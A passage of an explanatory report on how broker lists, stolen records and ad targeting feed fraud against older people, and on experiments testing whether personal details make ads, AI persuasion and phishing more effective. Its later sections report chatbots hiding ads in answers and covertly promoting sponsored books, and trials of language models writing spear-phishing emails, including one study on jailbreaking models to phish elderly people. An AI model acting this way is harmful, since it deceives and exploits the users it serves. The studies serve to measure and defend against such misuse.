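Evidence at the trial showed what a single client did with the data. Reger and Lytle sold it nearly 100 lists, and it used them to defraud more than 218,000 people of more than $23.7 million, according to the Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The average loss was

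$23.7 million / 218,000 = $109.

That average hides a group who lost much more. Over 12,000 people fell for the scheme more than 20 times each. Most of the victims' cheques in the indictment were for $20. If that was the usual payment here too, those 12,000 people lost at least

12,000 × 21 × $20 = $5 million,

which is about a fifth of the money from less than 6 per cent of the victims.

### Following a list to a victim's cheque

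Prosecutors used dated files and cheques to connect particular victims' losses to Epsilon's sale of names to fraudsters. Proof of the sale alone would not have shown that connection. According to the indictment, an Epsilon employee emailed a client a link to consumer data on 13 June 2016 for a mailing dated 30 June, and the data included details of three victims, identified as N.F., R.H. and L.M.

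All three posted cheques that summer. R.H. posted four between 3 August and 7 September, totalling $90. The cheque numbers run from 1030 to 1068, so the cheques probably came from the same chequebook. The jury found both defendants guilty on seven counts of mail fraud, each concerning something sent by post.

An investigator who wants to repeat this needs the delivered file, a copy of the letter and the cheque:

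- The file shows that the fraudster had the name before the victim paid.
- The letter shows what the victim was told.
- The payee on the cheque connects the payment to that letter.

Some doubt remains even with all three, because the fraudster may have rented the same name from another company. The fraudster's own mailing file can help if it includes a code showing which list each name came from.

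### KBM and Macromark

KBM Group ran a similar shared database, called iBehavior, with more than 100 million households and at least 2,500 clients. Between 2012 and 2018, its staff licensed data to more than a dozen clients they knew were fraudulent, according to the Justice Department's charge in *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021). After seeing one client's sample letters, a general manager wrote: "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people."

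KBM did check some of its clients. Its finance department found online complaints that one client was a scam, and the controller refused it credit. The same general manager and a vice president persuaded the controller to reverse the decision, and KBM then licensed more than 100,000 names to the client. An investigator should therefore ask a broker for its rejected applications and any later reversals, as well as its written policy.

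Macromark was a list broker that arranged for one company to rent another's list and took a commission. According to the charge in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020), the best list for a fraudulent letter was generally one of people who had fallen for a similar letter. Macromark kept samples of its clients' letters and used them to recommend lists. In 2012 the owner of one list refused a rental and told a Macromark executive about a man whose wife had Alzheimer's disease and believed she had won a prize.

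Victims' names circulated on a large scale. In 2015 Macromark arranged more than 1,300 rentals of its clients' astrology and sweepstakes lists, with over 7.4 million names in all, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. BDK Mailing GmbH* (2017). The total counts a person once for each list they appear on.

| | Epsilon | KBM | Macromark |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chose names | Predictive models | Predictive models | Matching lists to similar letters |
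| Period | 2008–2017 | 2012–2018 | 2005–2016 |
| People whose data it supplied to fraudsters | More than 30 million | Millions | Millions |
| Payment | $150 million | $42 million | $1 million |
| Legal result | Deferred prosecution | Deferred prosecution, then dismissal | Guilty plea |

Macromark admitted that its lists led to losses of at least $9.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. Two of its executives also pleaded guilty. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. KBM Group, LLC*, KBM's $42 million consisted of $33.5 million for victims and an $8.5 million fine, and its case ended in December 2023.

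Summaries of these cases are not always reliable. *Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations* (Simmons and Sherman, 2022) says that all three companies pleaded guilty, although only Macromark did, and that KBM paid the government nothing. It also points out that the settlements did not require the companies to change their algorithms.

### Why the lists kept returning to the same people

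Macromark's method finds only people who have already answered a fraudulent letter. A predictive model can also find people who resemble them, so a scheme can keep growing after it has used up the existing lists of victims.

A model trained on responses has a further weakness, because it learns only about people who received a letter. Suppose that two people are equally likely to answer, with a 5 per cent chance each time. One gets a single letter in a year and the other gets 40. The first has a 5 per cent chance of paying at least once. The second has a chance of

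1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87 per cent.

The database will probably record the second person as a responder and the first as someone who ignored an offer. If the model doesn't account for how many letters each person was sent, the second person will get even more. Some of the apparent difference in their vulnerability would come from the number of letters they were sent.

### How much the predictions added

Predictive lists were cheap. Heygate, writing for Campaign Asia, quotes a list broker's estimate that smaller clients paid $60 to $70 for 1,000 names from KBM's database, or about 7 cents a name. Suppose that printing and posting a letter costs another 50 cents, and that each person who answers sends $20:

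| List of 10,000 names | Share who pay | Money received | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | $2,000 | $5,700 | Loss of $3,700 |
| Predicted responders | 4% | $8,000 | $5,700 | Profit of $2,300 |

With these invented response rates, the scheme makes money only if it uses predictions. But victims often pay more than once, and if each eventually sent $109, the average for Epsilon's client, even the random list would bring in $10,900, before subtracting the cost of further letters. Prosecutors called Macromark's lists "essential" to its clients. Any mail fraud needs names and addresses, so their statement does not show how many people a fraudster could have cheated with an ordinary mailing list.

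The published evidence from these cases proves that the targets were chosen using predictions. It doesn't show how much fraud the predictions added, because it includes no comparison of predicted responders with people chosen at random.

All three cases also predate today's language models, but fraud by letter continues. In November 2026 a man extradited from Germany faced charges over an alleged $4 million psychic mail scam, according to WBAP's *Man Extradited In $4 Million Psychic Mail Scam* (2026). An investigator would have to find out who supplied the addresses to learn whether his alleged victims were chosen using predictions.

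### Frauds built on stolen customer records

A scammer who pretends to work for a bank is more likely to succeed if he knows who its customers are. In 2025 criminals bribed support workers outside the United States for information about customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They obtained names, addresses, phone numbers, emails and images of identity documents, according to Fox Business' *Coinbase estimates cyberattack could cost crypto exchange up to $400M*. They then posed as Coinbase employees and persuaded customers to transfer their cryptocurrency.

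Fortune (2025) reports that the theft affected more than 69,000 customers and that the stolen information dated back to December 2024. Coinbase did not say how many lost money. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

Coinbase told regulators that the incident could cost it between $180 million and $400 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). That is roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each affected customer. The estimate also covers costs other than scam losses, and many of the 69,000 customers may have lost nothing, so these figures should not be read as the average loss to the scams.

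Coinbase's statements are good evidence that the theft led to scams. It is less clear how many insiders took part. TaskUs, a contractor that employed some of the support workers, said that only two of its employees stole data and disputed claims of a wider infiltration. According to a later Fortune (2025) article, TaskUs also alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees were involved.

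A caller who pretends to work for Coinbase may be dialing numbers at random, but one who describes the customer's identity document is much more likely to have the stolen file. Other companies may also hold a copy of the document, however. If the support system's access log is complete, it can show whether a bribed worker opened that customer's record before the call.

Coinbase told affected customers that it would never phone them with instructions to move their money. This warning may have prevented some losses and led people to report calls they would otherwise have ignored, so any comparison of scam losses between affected and unaffected customers would have to account for it.

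Companies can also misuse records themselves. Troy Health, which sells Medicare plans, admitted to a scheme that used AI and automation software to obtain people's Medicare information illegally and enrol them in its plans, according to the Justice Department's *Troy Health, Inc. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement*. The software helped the company get real records, which is different from guessing that someone is ill. An investigator who hears that a fraud "used AI" should ask whether the AI was used to get records or to make guesses about people.

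The licence scans that criminals offered for sale in 2026 would be useful for impersonation too. To show that a particular scammer had used one, an investigator would need to match the scan to a document used in the fraud, for example by finding the same glare or crooked edge in both.

### Scam advertisements

A fraudster can reach likely victims without obtaining anyone's data. Large advertising platforms learn which users click on an advertisement or fill in its form, and show it to more people like them. Epsilon's models similarly selected people to receive letters, but an advertising platform keeps the names of the people it selects, and the fraudster learns only who responds.

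*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025), by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, is based on internal documents he obtained from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In them, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.

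The $16 billion includes banned goods, so it is not an estimate of revenue from scams alone. The other two figures imply a price of

$7 billion / (15 billion × 365) = 0.13 cents

each time an advertisement appeared. A fraudster could therefore show an advertisement about 450 times for the 57 cents that a letter cost in the earlier example.

Horwitz also reported that people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treated the click as a sign of interest. If Ruth clicks on an advertisement for a false diabetes cure, she may see more scam advertisements, even if no advertiser has ever had her name.

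According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the company's software estimated the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more. Meta charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices. If the estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers scored at 90 per cent were fraudsters, and they could keep advertising at the higher price.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but it did not give Reuters a corrected figure. It also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, though, as with robocall complaints, fewer reports may not mean fewer scams. Two US senators then asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and in December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertising.

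Internal documents are strong evidence of what a company estimated, but the estimate can still be wrong. To check it, outsiders would take a random sample of the advertisements that users saw, investigate the advertisers, and count the frauds.

To trace a scam advertisement, an investigator should ask the platform for the advertiser's payment details, the audience it chose, any customer list it uploaded and the goal it set. The last three show whether the advertiser brought personal data to the platform, such as a list of likely diabetics, or selected all adults, asked for as many sign-ups as possible and let the platform's software choose the victims.

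### Apple's tracking limits and fraud complaints

Court cases cover only the frauds that investigators found. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and Huan Tang looked for a wider effect of tracking on fraud. In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused. The rule did not apply to Android phones, so tracking fell most where many people had iPhones.

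The researchers compared financial-fraud complaints across American postcode areas before and after the change. A 10 per cent increase in an area's share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of about 3 per cent in complaints.

Suppose that complaints fall from 100 to 97 a month in an area with many iPhones, and rise from 80 to 84 in an area with few. That is a fall of 3 per cent and a rise of 5 per cent, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 8 per cent. The first area's higher starting number does not affect the result, because the method compares percentage changes.

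The method assumes that, without Apple's rule, complaints in the two areas would have changed at the same rate. That may not have been true in 2021, because iPhone owners tend to have higher incomes, and the pandemic and the government's relief payments affected richer and poorer areas differently. If fraud involving relief payments rose mainly in areas with few iPhones, Apple's rule would appear to have reduced fraud even if it had no effect.

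One check on this is to compare trends before April 2021. Another is to look at complaints that have little to do with tracking, such as disputes over mortgage payments. If those also fell in areas with many iPhones, something other than Apple's rule was probably responsible.

Complaints are also an imperfect measure of fraud, since people in some areas may have become less willing to complain. And the study cannot show how less tracking would have reduced fraud. Fraudsters might have had fewer profiles to buy or steal, or advertising platforms might have become worse at finding people who respond to scams. The result is a reason to think that tracking contributes to fraud in general, but it is not evidence about the call Ruth received.

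### What official loss figures leave out

Two US agencies publish the best-known totals. These are for 2024, from the FBI's *Internet Crime Report* and the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book*:

| Type of fraud | Losses reported to the FBI | Losses reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| All types | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Investment fraud | $6.6 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Impostor scams | Spread over several categories | $3.0 billion |
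| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests by email) | $2.8 billion | No separate category |
| Technical-support fraud | $1.5 billion | Part of impostor scams |

Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because a victim can report to both agencies. The FBI's total also includes computer crimes such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

Most victims report to neither. People aged 60 and over reported losing $1.9 billion in 2023, but the FTC estimated in *Protecting Older Consumers* (2024) that they actually lost between $7.1 billion and $61.5 billion. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how often people who lose large sums report the loss.

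Under-reporting can also distort comparisons between types of fraud. Suppose victims report losing $6 billion to investment fraud and $600 million to romance fraud, in which the fraudster pretends to love the victim. Investment fraud looks ten times as large. But if victims report a fifth of losses from investment fraud and a twentieth of losses from romance fraud, the true figures are $30 billion and $12 billion, and investment fraud is only two and a half times as large.

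A rise in reported losses may reflect more fraud, larger losses per victim or more reporting. A November 2026 WBAP article describes rising losses among older Americans, but the rise alone does not show that fraudsters have better data about them.

The categories describe the story the fraudster told and sometimes how he made contact, but not whether he found the victim through a broker's list, a stolen file, an advertising platform or random dialling. If Ruth gave the caller her insurance number and then reported the fraud, her complaint would look the same in all four cases.

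The 2024 breakdowns by type of fraud had no category for AI either. Asking victims would help only a little, because they cannot always recognise an AI voice and are even less likely to know whether software predicted that they would respond. Experiments on phishing and cloned voices can measure how well these tools work, but not how many real frauds use them.

More useful questions for a complaint form would be whether the fraudster knew something the victim had not told him, and which companies also knew it. Each answer would still be a guess, but if hundreds of victims with little else in common named the same pharmacy, investigators would know whose access logs to request first.

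## Measuring whether personal details make ads and scams work better

A caller who knows that someone in a household has diabetes may be no more successful than one who reads the same script without knowing this. To measure the effect of a personal detail, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive either a message that uses it or an otherwise identical message that doesn't. Few published experiments do exactly this, and summaries of those that do often quote a different comparison.

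### The comparison that answers the question

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system sells more glucose monitors when it knows something about the customer. They split 4,000 adults at random into four groups of 1,000 and offer everyone the same monitor at the same price. With invented results:

| Who writes the offer | Sales without personal details | Sales with personal details |
|---|---|---|
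| A human | 20 | 24 |
| An AI | 30 | 33 |

Personal details raised the AI's sales by 10 per cent, from 30 to 33. Someone writing a press release could instead report a 65 per cent increase by comparing the AI that had details with the human who had none, but most of that increase came from replacing the human writer with the AI.

A difference of three sales could also easily be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 3 to 3.3 per cent, the researchers would need more than 50,000 people in each group. They could also add a group that receives somebody else's details, which would show whether the details have to be right.

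Personal details can also increase sales by helping a company choose whom to contact, as a broker's list does. An experiment in which everyone gets the same offer and only the wording varies does not measure this benefit.

### Why an advertising platform's click data are not enough

Advertisers often run two versions of an advertisement and let the platform report which gets more clicks. In these A/B tests, the platform's software also chooses who sees each version. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of a landscaping company with one advertisement about sustainability and another about beauty. The platform may show the first to people who like the outdoors and the second to people who like home decoration, so the company can't tell whether one advertisement got more clicks because of its content or its audience.

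The distortion can be large. Suppose that keen shoppers click 4 per cent of the time and everyone else 1 per cent, whichever version they see:

| Version | Keen shoppers who saw it | Others who saw it | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,000 | 8,000 | 160 |
| Personalised | 6,000 | 4,000 | 280 |

The personalised version gets 75 per cent more clicks, although the wording made no difference to anyone.

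Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often the audiences in Meta's A/B tests differ. Most of the researchers work for Meta, which gave them data that outsiders can't get. They compared audiences in 181,890 tests on traits such as age and sex, and on 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to represent each user. In 22 per cent of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

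Meta also offers "Lift tests", which have a control group that never sees the advertisement. The software selects both groups in the same way, then shows the control group the next advertisement in the auction. Across 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16 per cent of comparisons exceeded the threshold. A Lift test can therefore show whether a campaign caused sales among the people Meta chose to reach, but it can't separate the effect of personal wording from the effect of choosing those people.

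Burtch and colleagues point out that Meta intends A/B tests to work this way, because advertisers want to know how each version will perform with the platform's targeting switched on. They also found no imbalance in the 20 tests where both versions had identical settings, including where the advertisement could appear. This is encouraging, but those 20 were a tiny share of the tests.

### Advertisements matched to personality

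*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of matching ads to people's personalities. Facebook did not let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers used Likes. From a database of users who had taken a personality test, they picked Likes that were common among extraverts or introverts, or among people with high or low openness to new experiences. They then aimed ads at people with those Likes, inferring each person's personality trait, usually from a single Like.

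In the first two experiments, each audience saw some advertisements written for its own personality type and some written for the opposite type, so an advertisement's general appeal could not be mistaken for an effect of matching it to personality. The third experiment used a single, mostly introverted audience and compared a message written for introverts with the company's usual one.

| Product | Outcome | Matched, per 100,000 people reached | Mismatched or usual, per 100,000 |
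|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Installations | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Installations | 374 | 324 |

People who saw a matched advertisement for beauty products were 54 per cent more likely to buy, or about five more purchases per 100,000 people. Clicks were the same in both groups, at 0.33 per cent, so a study that counted only clicks would have found no effect.

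The objection to these results is that Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw which advertisement. In the crossword experiment, the advertisement for people with low openness reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience, while the one for people with high openness reached 8,926. The people who saw each advertisement may also have differed, which could bias the result in a way that unequal numbers alone would not. If the software was better at finding likely buyers for a matched advertisement, matching would raise sales even if the wording persuaded nobody. Burtch and colleagues credit Eckles and co-authors with raising this problem in 2018.

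Another weakness of the puzzle-game experiment is that its tailored message might have been the better one for any audience. Matz and colleagues say their additional analysis shows that this does not fully explain the result.

The experiments are good evidence that campaigns with advertisements matched to personality sold more on Facebook, but weaker evidence that people buy more because a message suits their personality.

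Later work used a language model instead of a human copywriter. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written iPhone advertisements, each aimed at a different personality trait. When the advertisement was aimed at extraverts, participants said they would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. No platform chose who saw the advertisements, but participants only said what they would pay and did not have to buy the phone.

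### A debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) came close to the four-group design. In the study, 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes. Each participant faced either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

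The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. They compared every group with debates between humans who had no personal details:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
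| Human with details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The headline figure of 81.2 per cent combines the effect of the personal details with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the details, which is an increase of 48.7 per cent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally called this increase statistically significant, but in *Author Correction* (September 2026) they reported that they had made a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none.

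*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, still wrongly attributes the whole 81.2 per cent to personalisation. It also describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation by a language model.

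### A much larger experiment found a small effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to change their minds.

The researchers tested three ways of using personal information. In one, the model received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two added nine demographic and political facts, and used all of this information either to train the model or to choose the most persuasive of several replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than one point.

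Other changes mattered more than personalisation. With only a basic instruction to persuade, models moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Personalisation had a real effect, but it was only about a twentieth of the 8.34 points.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates in each of the groups that faced GPT-4, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the British experiments, and an effect of that size falls well within their corrected interval. If the true effect is small, only the British experiments were large enough to measure it.

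The designs might also explain part of the difference. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, so facts supplied in advance could have helped it choose a single argument. Conversations in the British experiments averaged seven turns, which is long enough for a model to learn a lot about someone's views and leaves less for a profile to add. An experiment could test this by varying conversation length and the amount of personal information independently.

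Neither study tested sales, where personal details may help more. A model that knows Ruth's father has diabetes could choose a product she needs, even if knowing her age hardly helps it change her mind about school uniforms.

### When the details are wrong

Most experiments give the model accurate information, but many entries in a broker's file are wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals with correct details, somebody else's details or no details. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals with the wrong details did worse than generic ones in both.

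A company therefore needs to know the precision of its list before it tailors anything. Suppose that a generic letter persuades 10 per cent of people, a correctly tailored one 12 per cent and a wrongly tailored one 6 per cent. If *p* is the share of people whose details are right, tailoring pays only when

12*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 10,

so at least two thirds of the details must be right. The list of likely diabetics that includes Ruth has a precision of 30 per cent. A letter that assumed everyone on it had diabetes would persuade only 7.8 per cent of them. The company would do better to use the list to choose recipients and leave diabetes out of the wording.

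An AI can also write good advertisements without a profile of the reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had people choose between advertisements written by AI and by human experts. When both were written for a personality type, people chose the AI's advertisement 51.1 per cent of the time, which is effectively a tie. In a second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, and people chose the AI's 59.1 per cent of the time. Both studies compared AI with human writers, so they do not show how much personalisation helps either. People also chose the advertisement they liked, which may not be the one that sells more.

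*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar gaps between opinions and behaviour in recent research on conversations with AI about charity. Changing the AI's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change whether they donated.

### Personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers

A chatbot could use a profile more subtly by mentioning a product within its advice. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built one that did this in *GenAI Advertising*, also known as *Ads that Talk Back*. The chatbot inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation, then worked a product related to the topic into its answer. The 179 participants used a version without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements or one with a "Sponsored" link beside the answer. They thought they were helping to assess the chatbot's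 personality.

Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Some thought the links were references to credible sources. Participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers as more credible and helpful than did those who used it without advertisements.

Ratings were lower when the advertisements had labels, and people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. However, about half of the participants shown a label did not notice it, and almost nobody clicked on it for an explanation. More of them asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. When the researchers asked directly about advertising, participants in every group described the idea as intrusive, and some called it manipulative.

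The experiment had no group that saw random, untargeted advertisements, so it can't show that personalisation caused any of these reactions. Each group was small, with about 30 people for each model and version. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity. ChatGPT puts its advertisements below the answer, where people may find them easier to recognise.

In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that were identical except for the position of an advertisement. They tended to prefer answers that made the advertisement less visible. When the advertisement carried a label, their preferences shifted towards putting it at the end.

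A chatbot can also steer purchases without a profile. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways:

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
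| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally effective at promoting books. Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this difference could be due to chance.

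The models often connected a sponsored book to something the reader had said. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did this more often, but the models decided when to do it, so a reader's existing interest might have led to both the personal references and the choice. Playing down the other books was even more strongly associated with a sponsored choice. The experiment also provides little evidence about expensive purchases, since the average book cost $7.40.

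Labels and warnings may not protect people from advertisements matched to their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested political advertisements matched to people's openness to new experiences, and found that they kept a persuasive advantage even when people were warned about the targeting.

### What the phishing trials measured

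Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to make people click a link or hand over information. Spear-phishing is a version written for one particular person with the help of details about them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent harmless imitations to 101 people, mostly recruited through universities. They assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25:

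| Type of email | Personal detail | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control group) | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email that suited the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | Individual profile from an online search | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | Individual profile from an online search | 56% |

The AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control email, which came from the researchers' own spam. But the emails differed in more than personal detail, because all except the control used established persuasion techniques. A better control would have been an AI email of the same quality without the personal details.

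The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which fitted students and researchers in general, and it did as well as the emails the AI wrote for each person. Knowing where a person studied or worked may therefore have been enough. However, with 25 people in a group, a result of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from individual detail.

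Participants had signed up to receive what they thought were targeted marketing emails, so they may have clicked more readily than people who weren't expecting any. They had also told the researchers their affiliation and field, and knowing the affiliation made it easier for the AI to find the right person online. The information the AI gathered was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Each received one to three emails. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The click rate per email was 4.5 per cent (12 of 268).

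This trial had no control group, so it does not show that the AI emails worked better than ordinary spam. It also did not test detailed profiles, because the researchers used shared templates. With 108 participants, the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 per cent. The two trials do not show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the two groups received different emails. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

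*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails based on public social media data, compared with real phishing emails. It did not measure clicks, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not send the AI-written emails to the people they were about. Ratings can show whether a message seems convincing, but people read an email differently when asked to rate it than when clearing an inbox. The study therefore does not replicate the 2024 click trial with newer models.

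In a proper replication, researchers would send harmless emails of equal quality to three groups of several hundred people each. One group's emails would contain correct personal details, another's would contain wrong details, and the third's would contain none. The researchers would record whether people went beyond the first click.

### What a click implies about money

Nobody in either trial lost money. To lose money in a real scam, a person usually has to click, believe the next page or caller, and send a payment that the bank doesn't stop. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

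Losses may therefore rise less than clicks do. Suppose 100 people receive ordinary spam, 12 click and one of them pays. Another 100 receive a tailored email and 54 click. If the same share of those who click pay, the tailored email will have four or five victims. But if the extra people clicked out of curiosity and left when asked for money, it will still have only one. Purchases can also rise while clicks stay the same, as happened with the beauty advertisements.

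### When tailoring is worth a fraudster's effort

Even a small benefit can matter if tailoring is cheap. A fraudster gains from tailoring a message when

increase in the chance of success × amount stolen > cost of tailoring.

Suppose that tailoring raises the chance that a person pays from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Researching someone by hand costs $20, and an AI does it for $1:

| Amount the fraudster could steal | Average extra gain per person | Worth $20 by hand? | Worth $1 by AI? |
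|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0.60 | No | No |
| $2,000 | $4 | No | Yes |
| $20,000 | $40 | Yes | Yes |

With AI, the smallest theft that justifies tailoring falls from $10,000 to $500. A fraudster working by hand would tailor messages only for fairly wealthy people and send everyone else the same one. With AI, researching someone with modest savings, such as Ruth, is also profitable. If there are 100 people in the $20,000 group and 10,000 in the $2,000 group, tailoring by hand adds an average of 0.2 victims, while tailoring with AI adds about 20.

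The result depends heavily on how well tailoring works. If it raised the chance of success by only 0.2 in 1,000, the smallest worthwhile theft for the AI would be $5,000. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. Any such estimate has to assume how many clicks lead to a loss, which their trial did not measure.

### Testing whether people recognise a cloned voice

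A fraudster can use a cloned voice to make a call personal without knowing anything about the victim's health or income. The fraudster does need a recording of someone the victim knows, and must know about their relationship.

A fair test of whether people can detect cloned voices includes both real and cloned recordings, because otherwise a listener who called every voice fake would get a perfect score. Researchers should also ask separately whether the voice sounds human and whether it sounds like the person it imitates, because a listener might notice a slightly mechanical tone and still believe the caller is their grandson on a bad line.

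Being able to spot most voice clones offers little protection when cloned calls are rare, because most of the calls a listener rejects will be genuine. Suppose listeners reject 70 per cent of clones and 30 per cent of real voices. If 10 out of 10,000 calls that seem to come from relatives are clones, the listeners would reject seven clones and 2,997 genuine calls.

Laboratory listeners know that some voices are fake, but Ruth's father would have no such warning, and a phone line could hide faults that are audible through headphones. The score also doesn't measure how many people would send money. Researchers could measure that safely by making surprise calls to consenting families, asking for something harmless, and comparing how often people comply with a relative's cloned voice and with an unfamiliar one.

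### What is known about real fraudsters' use of AI

Experiments only show what a tool can do for researchers, so evidence of real use has to come from criminals' accounts, devices, victims or workers. The news agency Reuters, which worked with Heiding and Lermen on their project, documented people whom criminals had abducted and forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, using language models to deceive victims. This is direct evidence that organised fraudsters use AI, but it does not establish that the models worked from profiles of the victims or that the models increased the amount stolen.

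AI companies can see some of this use because they hold the prompts. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic has described similar action against misuse of Claude. The number of networks is a poor measure of how often fraudsters profile people, because "malicious" covers more than fraud, a fraudster may use AI only to translate a standard message, and companies count only the accounts they catch. AI companies also cannot see what criminals do with models they download and run on their own computers.

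An investigator trying to establish that a fraudster profiled victims with AI should look in the account's records for personal data given to the model, an inference or ranking it produced, and a later message to the same person that used that inference or ranking. The AI company will seldom know whether that person paid, and the bank that handled the payment will not have the prompts, so someone has to match the two sets of records by name and date.

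## Reducing the supply of profiles and the harm they do

Ruth can try to limit the harm from her false diabetes label at six points: when a company collects her data, software makes an inference, a broker sells it, a platform chooses who sees an advertisement, a stranger rings, or money leaves her account. An early remedy can prevent several later uses of the same record, but it cannot remove copies that buyers already hold. Remedies at the last two points also work against a fraudster who has none of her data and dialled her number at random.

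### Limiting what companies collect

A browser can send every website a signal, such as Global Privacy Control, that the user does not want their data sold or shared. California will require browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027, as EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup* explains, so Ruth could object once instead of on every site. The signal doesn't stop a shop from recording her purchases for its own use, so the pharmacy would still have a record of the test strips.

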